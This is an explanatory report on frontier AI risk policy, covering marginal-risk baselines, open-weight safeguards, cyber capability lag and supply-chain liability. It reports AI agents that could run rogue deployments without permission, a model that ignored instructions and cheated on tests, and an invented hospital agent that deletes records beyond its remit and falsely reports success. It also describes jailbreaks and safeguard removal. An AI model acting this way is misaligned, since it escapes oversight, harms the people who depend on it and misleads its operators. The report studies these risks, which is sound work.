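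Blocking a release can increase harm. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot that seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, or 100 people in total. A rival wants to release a chatbot that is half as dangerous. If half the users switch to it, the total falls to 75. If it instead attracts ten million people who would not otherwise have used a chatbot, the total rises to 150. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the new chatbot will draw users from a more dangerous one or attract new users, which safety tests don't measure.

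Williams and colleagues write that a second model would add no misuse risk only if criminals knew about the first model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A famous chatbot could add risk even if an obscure open-weight model were equally capable, because some people with bad intentions won't have heard of the obscure one or won't manage to run it.

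The company would also have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company will usually be even less certain about a rival's model.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because anyone with enough hardware can test them. The case for counting what is already available is therefore strongest when the baseline is a widely used open-weight model. It is much weaker when the baseline is a rival's closed model, and weaker still when the company only expects the rival to release one.

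### Other ways to set a limit

An assessor can prevent drift by comparing every release with the same starting point. If the baseline is fixed at 1% and the limit is 50% above it, or 1.5%, the fifth release in the earlier example would fail because it would raise the risk to 1.61%. The developer might object that its model adds only 0.15 percentage points, whereas the first four added 0.46 between them and face no restriction. A fixed baseline also gets harder to use as it ages, because once people are used to working with AI, it will be hard to find out what they could have done with the tools of 2023.

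Another option is to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable against an absolute limit, regardless of what others are doing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most mature safety-critical industries check systems against acceptability criteria set in advance, while frontier developers mostly use capability levels as triggers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the protections required for each specified in advance. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people has an expected harm of 100 deaths, the same as a 1 in 10 chance of killing 1,000.

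These tiers would not become looser when rivals took more risk. But someone has to assign each model to the right tier, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative. Numerical estimates often come from experts, who could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, whereas nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates.

A limit on each model's risk doesn't limit the total risk, which grows with the number of models. If each model is allowed a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and the risks are independent, fifty models at that limit carry a combined yearly risk of about 4.9%.

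An industry-wide *risk budget* would limit total risk directly. A regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable each year and divide it among developers. A budget of 1% split equally among nine developers would give each about 0.11%. This would deal with both gradual drift and equal models, because the regulator would track the total.

It would also treat open and closed releases differently. A developer that withdraws a closed model could get its share of the budget back, but an open-weight release would keep counting against the budget for as long as attackers found the copies useful.

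Dividing a risk budget among developers would be very difficult in practice. New companies would need a share, and the regulator would have to decide whose budget shrinks when someone downstream modifies a model and makes it more dangerous. Pollution limits work because inspectors can measure emissions. Nobody can yet measure a model's risk of catastrophe that well, so each developer would have a strong incentive to argue for a lower estimate.

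For now, the most workable option is probably for developers to report both the increase in risk over today's models and the increase since a fixed date. The first figure helps to decide whether blocking a release would achieve anything, and the second shows when everybody needs stronger defences or tighter limits. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks for less, recommending that developers state which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

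### What tests of a single model miss

Choosing the right baseline doesn't correct for risks that the tests leave out, such as those from distillation. The developer of a closed model may decide that the model is safe to release because it can monitor customers and ban abusers. If another company distils a model from it, that model can have some of the same abilities without those protections. A full assessment of the original would include the risk from likely copies, but neither company has much reason to count it, because the original developer didn't build the copies and the company that did can say that the ability already existed.

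Another gap is that people can combine models. Suppose a harmful project has two stages, and both must succeed. One model succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. Either model alone completes the project 9% of the time, but someone who uses each model for its stronger stage succeeds 81% of the time. Releasing the second model therefore makes success nine times as likely, even though the two models would score the same on tests of the whole project and the second would seem to add nothing. This is why Williams and colleagues doubt that criminals would gain nothing from a second model.

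Tests before release also can't cover every later version of a model. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Someone who weakens them on purpose can share the result, so one successful modification may reach many users.

The developer of an open-weight model also can't see how people use it. A closed developer that underestimates a risk may notice abuse in its records and correct its assessment. An open-weight developer has to rely on outsiders to report what went wrong, and may never find out which model was involved.

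Some harms can occur without any one model misbehaving. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls these systemic risks and notes that responsibility for them is spread across many organisations. For example, many firms' trading agents could each follow a sensible rule to sell when prices fall and together cause a crash, even though testing each agent alone would reveal nothing wrong.

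Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills and tools, which can do things together that none can do alone. Each agent might then test below a capability threshold that the group had crossed. They propose safeguards for the whole network, such as controlled markets in which agents deal with one another, reputation systems and audits. Single models have also become far more capable, which doesn't rule out a patchwork but does mean that evaluators still have to test models individually.

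### Unequal access to the evidence

Estimating the total risk requires comparable evidence about every developer, and outsiders don't have it. The nearest thing to an industry-wide assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could have made these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

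Those four companies are fewer than half of the nine frontier developers, and SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part. One careless developer can account for most of the total risk. Companies that let evaluators in are probably more careful than average, so the best evidence may come from the companies that add least to that risk.

METR acknowledged the limits of the exercise. A company could silently withdraw until it approved the use of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capability or safety. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them. This is understandable, but a company can't judge its marginal risk against a rival's model without such comparisons, and few organisations are as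 well placed as METR to make them.

A regulator who sees only released models may also be using a baseline that the leading developers have already passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The data on internal models make that argument hard to maintain.

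Those internal data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment is the clearest case of rivalry limiting what the public can learn. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

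They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. This uncertainty matters for aggregate risk because defenders have more time if the field's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 rather than 1.9.

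Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this was because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe, in general terms, the important evidence it had to leave out. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

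METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. Unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

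Anthropic has a serious reason to redact evidence that would help other companies speed up, since publishing it could increase the aggregate risk that outsiders want to estimate. But the information is also commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction protects the public and how much protects Anthropic's lead. A sole developer would have no rivals to help and could publish more, although it would face less pressure to give outsiders access.

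Showing the evidence to more people who don't compete with Anthropic would help. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. More evaluators at Anthropic would check METR's interpretation, but they wouldn't fill the gaps at other developers.

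Evaluators with access to several companies could also publish combined figures for the group. An average rate of progress across four developers would help rivals much less than detailed evidence from one, and it would be more useful for estimating aggregate risk. METR's pilot in early 2026 is a partial precedent, since the four companies could redact their own private information but could not veto the industry-level report.

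## Which safety measures survive an open-weight release, and how long a closed model's lead lasts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, safeguards that depend on controlling access stop working for anyone who runs a private copy, and trained refusals are often easy to remove. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works for longer, but it works better for biology than for hacking. A closed model's lead therefore matters because it is the time defenders have before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and without the protections. Most recent estimates for cybersecurity put that lead at four to seven months.

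### What happens to each safeguard

Some safeguards need control over access to the model, and others are part of the model itself:

| Safeguard | What it depends on | What happens when someone runs a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Control of access | The developer sees nothing |
| Filters on requests and answers | Control of access | They work only if that person installs them |
| Account bans and identity checks | Control of access | There is no account to ban |
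| Updates and withdrawal | Control of access | The old copy keeps working |
| Trained refusals | The model itself | They stay until someone removes them |
| Missing knowledge | The model itself | It stays missing until someone trains it in or supplies it |

Hosts and deployers can still add filters to their own systems. Mistral, a French AI company, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Such filters help organisations that want to prevent misuse, but they don't stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

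Closed models' safeguards fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many topics) in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can still fix these weaknesses.

Trained refusals can be patchy even before anyone tampers with them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released with open weights in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when evaluators used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks from ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and scores how far the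 model gets towards a working attack.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

These results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests that sound malicious. A developer could train a model to refuse more, but people who fix software often need the same help as attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the breach of its systems by OpenAI's models, American frontier models declined to help, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

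CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place throughout its tests, so the results show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. Someone who modified the weights could do more.

### Safeguards meant to last

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned dangerous facts would be harder to misuse. They built a filter that searched training documents for terms linked to biological threats, then used a classifier to judge the documents it flagged. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and those trained on filtered data knew much less about biological threats but did no worse on unrelated subjects.

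They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering substantially resisted this training and lasted more than ten times as long as safeguards added after the main training.

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it through a search tool. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, which often have web access. Filtering may also work less well in larger models, which could be better at inferring what the filter removed. GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model, has 753 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the models in the experiment.

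Filtering is also much less promising for hacking, which depends on the same skills as ordinary programming and debugging. Removing everything that helps a model attack software would leave it bad at writing and repairing software too.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a safeguard rather than remove knowledge. During training, the developer simulates attempts to undo the safeguard and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that safeguards trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the attack could defeat this method and a similar one. The developer can no longer respond once an attacker has the weights and can keep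 trying new approaches.

Developers can instead assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and measure how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. The company trained one copy on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

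The modified models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is probably the most useful test for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't rely on safeguards surviving the release. However, it only shows what the developer got out of the model, and someone with better methods or more computing power might get more.

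Further training can add a lot to an existing model's capabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.AI made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% about two months later. Z.AI had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended.

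Anyone could have started from the same published weights, but they would have needed something close to Z.AI's expertise, training tasks and computing power to get the same increase. Most criminals lack these resources, but some governments have them. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 that used much less training would have missed most of the increase.

### Z.AI's two-week delay

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

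The delay gave the security partners who already had access some time to find and fix flaws before attackers could run the model privately. That time could be valuable, because Z.AI said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux operating system, according to Axios.

Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over the model after release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that even without modifying the model, they could use simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

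Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but other tests support their findings. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen hacking scenarios and the model refused none. These tests don't measure how much worse the safeguards would have been without the extra two weeks.

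A two-week delay is also short. If open-weight models normally trail closed ones by five months, it gives defenders about 9% more time. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, and don't put an end date on these restrictions. A company that intends to publish its weights can only postpone losing control of the model, although a delay of several months would have given defenders much more time.

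### Measuring the lead

*Capability lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Evaluators estimate it by finding the closed model that performed about as well as the open-weight one and comparing their release dates.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the most advanced models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

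AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst with little knowledge of cybersecurity, and the hardest would typically need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

AISI also used simulated networks, which require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model at release. The estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight models, and others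 can be further behind.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much, at $12.50 per task compared with $0.28.

A low price per attempt can partly make up for poor reliability, because an attacker can afford to try repeatedly. If an attack works 10% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company, though, the failed attempts might alert someone. AISI's test networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the tests didn't penalise models for setting off alarms.

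AISI gives its network results less weight because it had only a few networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Newer models

GLM-5.3 considerably narrowed the gap in ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of the thirteen scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to compare GLM-5.3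 with earlier closed models.

The next large improvement came from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports some of the results. On one small network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

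There were too few attempts to show which model is better. Kimi succeeded in three of ten, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The results are still good evidence that the two models are broadly comparable, and AISI concludes that the lag has roughly held steady since July.

| Open-weight model | Source and test | Comparable closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
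| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, index of hacking ability | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to launch, 5 to published weights |

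The dates don't account for models that closed developers have not yet released. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, the open-weight model is two months further behind than the table shows. That extra time helps only the defenders the company chooses to work with.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between two models depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of maths problems and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, because the problems were too easy to separate them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

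Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are more trustworthy.

Memorised code causes a similar problem. Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after researchers had told it not to. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so both kinds of model look better at finding unfamiliar flaws than they are. The effect of memorisation on the lag is therefore unclear.

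The software around a model can also change the ranking. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep for one common type of web flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. An attacker with a slightly older model and good tools may therefore be more dangerous than one with the latest model and poor tools.

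A joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July seemed to show a much wider gap than AISI had found earlier that month. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the most capable American models, tested with their outer layer of safeguards off:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
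| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but it was closer to the leaders than GLM-5.2 was. The gap looks wider because the joint test measured distance from the newest closed models, while in its July study AISI looked for an older model of equal ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. Such a jump immediately widens the gap in ability, but it doesn't change how long ago closed models passed the level open-weight models have now reached.

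Kimi K3's lag also depends on whether we measure what it can do at all or what it can do reliably. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. The institutes were also less certain about Kimi K3's overall hacking ability than about other models', because they estimated Kimi K3's from ExploitBench alone. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 produced no verified solutions on Irregular's hardest tests.

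The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was better at other tasks than at hacking. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of how to exploit flaws. If this explanation is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight models.

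They may not slow it for long. GLM-5.3 appeared a month after Kimi K3 and scored 22 percentage points higher on ExploitBench, after Z.AI trained it directly on cyber tasks. A developer that can build its own training tasks doesn't need to copy cyber skills from a competitor.

### The defenders' window

OpenAI's Greg Brockman calls the time before these abilities spread a "defenders window". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) describes it as a limited period when defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen critical systems before powerful attack tools become widespread.

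Defenders have already used one such period. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had access to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues consider similarly capable.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Suppose an open-weight model arrives five months after the closed model, and defenders need two months to find a flaw and one to fix it. Users then have two months to update. That is easily enough time to update a web browser, but a hospital that needs a year to update or replace its equipment will be exposed for ten months.

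Security fixes can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before it reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in Firefox. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. A user only had to visit a malicious web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

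Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building the test environment, so an attack would cost a beginner more than $1,000. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. No provider's safeguards, including Z.AI's, stopped the attacks.

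A lead of several months can therefore shrink to a day or two for each flaw once its fix is public. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which may be too slow. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship and getting it to users faster. They spent around $100,000 on computing in attacks on Chrome that failed, although a stronger model or better prompts might have succeeded.

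Defenders need access to the best closed models to use the window before open-weight models catch up. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Defenders abroad still benefit when someone else fixes software they share, but they couldn't use Mythos to check their own systems. Small organisations and volunteer programmers may also struggle to join a restricted programme. Open-weight models can help them, and Z.AI offers to scan open-source projects for flaws, but once those models are released, attackers have them too.

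It's still unclear how much harm the spread of these models has caused. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public evidence of a major effect.

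A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by his argument but is now nervous about it. The rise in disclosures is hard to interpret, because defenders who find and report flaws before anyone exploits them also add to the count. The number of successful attacks would be a better measure, though victims may not discover them for months.

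AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to complete it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could break into the network in the first half of 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier that year. Software companies can use the time until then to find flaws and speed up their updates, but organisations will need to protect equipment they can't update by then in other ways, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

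## Who is responsible for harm when many organisations handle one model

When an AI model harms someone, several organisations may each have caused part of the harm. Laws in the European Union, California and New York place most duties on the company that trained the model. Companies that modify, host or use it have much lighter duties, although their choices often turn a minor flaw into an accident. These laws also do little to settle who should compensate the victim.

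### Many hands

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for something many people helped cause. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes her point that the most visible cause of a mishap is often far from the decision that led to it. If a hospital computer displays the wrong dose, the nurse who gives it is easy to identify, but a programmer at another company may have made the mistake.

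In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that AI services make this problem worse. A traditional software company assembled components into a finished product, so it could at least answer for the result. With AI services, each company often keeps control of its own component and sells access to it over the internet. The product works only while data flows between these companies, and typically none of them controls the whole chain.

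Each company also usually knows little about the chain beyond the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the *accountability horizon*. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's request. Every company in the chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. One company might tell a model to keep its answers short, unaware that another relies on the model to include long safety warnings.

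The horizon is a serious problem for risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a company built a model and how people use it. Often nobody knows both, so Cobbe and colleagues doubt that risk management is a suitable way to govern these systems at all. That seems too pessimistic, since companies can pass on test results and ask customers how they plan to use the model. But this only works if companies are willing to share the information or the law requires them to.

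When a model's weights are open, a downstream company can examine the model itself, but the original developer may not know that the company exists. Researchers also have relatively little evidence on which organisations depend on which others, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

### One accident, four organisations

In this invented example, a developer publishes the weights of a programming model. A second company trains the model further and sells it as an agent that maintains computer systems. A cloud company hosts the agent, and a hospital uses it. When the hospital's storage fills up, the agent deletes appointment records to make room, then reports that it has fixed the problem. Hundreds of patients miss treatment before anyone notices.

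| Organisation | What it knew | What it could have done | What it can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model sometimes deleted files when it got stuck | Trained the model differently, or published a warning | Release a better version, which leaves existing copies unchanged |
| Modifier | Its own training rewarded the agent for finishing quickly | Tested the agent on a full disk, or made it ask before deleting anything | Correct the agent for all its customers |
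| Host | A customer was running an agent | Kept a record of the agent's commands | Hand over the record, or suspend the agent |
| Deployer | The records were important and the agent could delete them | Withheld permission to delete, or kept better backups | Rebuild the records and contact the patients |

Each organisation has a fairly good excuse. The developer didn't expect anyone to give its model access to medical records. The modifier hadn't seen the developer's test results, the host had no reason to read its customer's commands, and the hospital assumed the seller had tested the product.

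*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users don't hear about such risks, all of which apply here. Companies keep information confidential, as the developer did with its tests. They may not realise they have created a risk, as when the modifier rewarded speed. The risk may also come from a combination, in this case of a bad habit, a full disk and permission to delete.

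The paper recommends dividing responsibility according to what each organisation contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The modifier is probably the most responsible by these criteria, because it chose the purpose, could easily have tested for this situation and can correct the agent everywhere. The hospital is also partly to blame because its backups were poor, and the developer because it did not disclose a habit it had noticed.

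Small changes to the scenario would change who is responsible. If the modifier had made the agent ask before deleting files and the hospital had turned that setting off, most of the responsibility would shift to the hospital. A fixed ranking of responsibility among developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers would therefore often be wrong. Judging each case on its facts is fairer, but makes it hard for companies to know in advance what they have to do.

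### Duties under the EU's AI Act

When the AI Act was still a proposal, Cobbe and colleagues warned that a company that repurposed an AI system could become responsible for how someone else had built it, while the original developer had no duties. The final Act partly addresses this by placing duties on developers of *general-purpose models*. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

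Under the Act, the developer of such a model is its provider. A provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

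A company that builds a product on the model takes on separate duties for the product, while the provider keeps its duties for the model. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that if a provider explicitly excludes the EU market, the company that brings the model into the EU becomes responsible for it instead. This keeps someone in Europe accountable for the model, but that company may know nothing about how the developer trained it.

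An organisation that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its duties are then generally limited to its modification. The original provider may still have duties, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If the modifier can't find out how much computation the original used, it compares its own use with a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

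This test spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but it measures how much computation a modifier used, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Someone can remove a model's trained refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computation. The limit also rises with the amount of computation used to train the original. A company could spend 3 × 10^25 operations modifying a model that took 10^26 to train and stay below the one-third limit. If it spent the same amount training a new model, the Act would presume that the model posed systemic risk.

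Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original computation. After four rounds, they would together have used more computation than the original developer, but none would have exceeded the one-third threshold. That threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a modification below it is significant.

Open-source models have a partial exemption. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A developer who does this doesn't have to write the technical documentation for regulators and downstream companies, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data.

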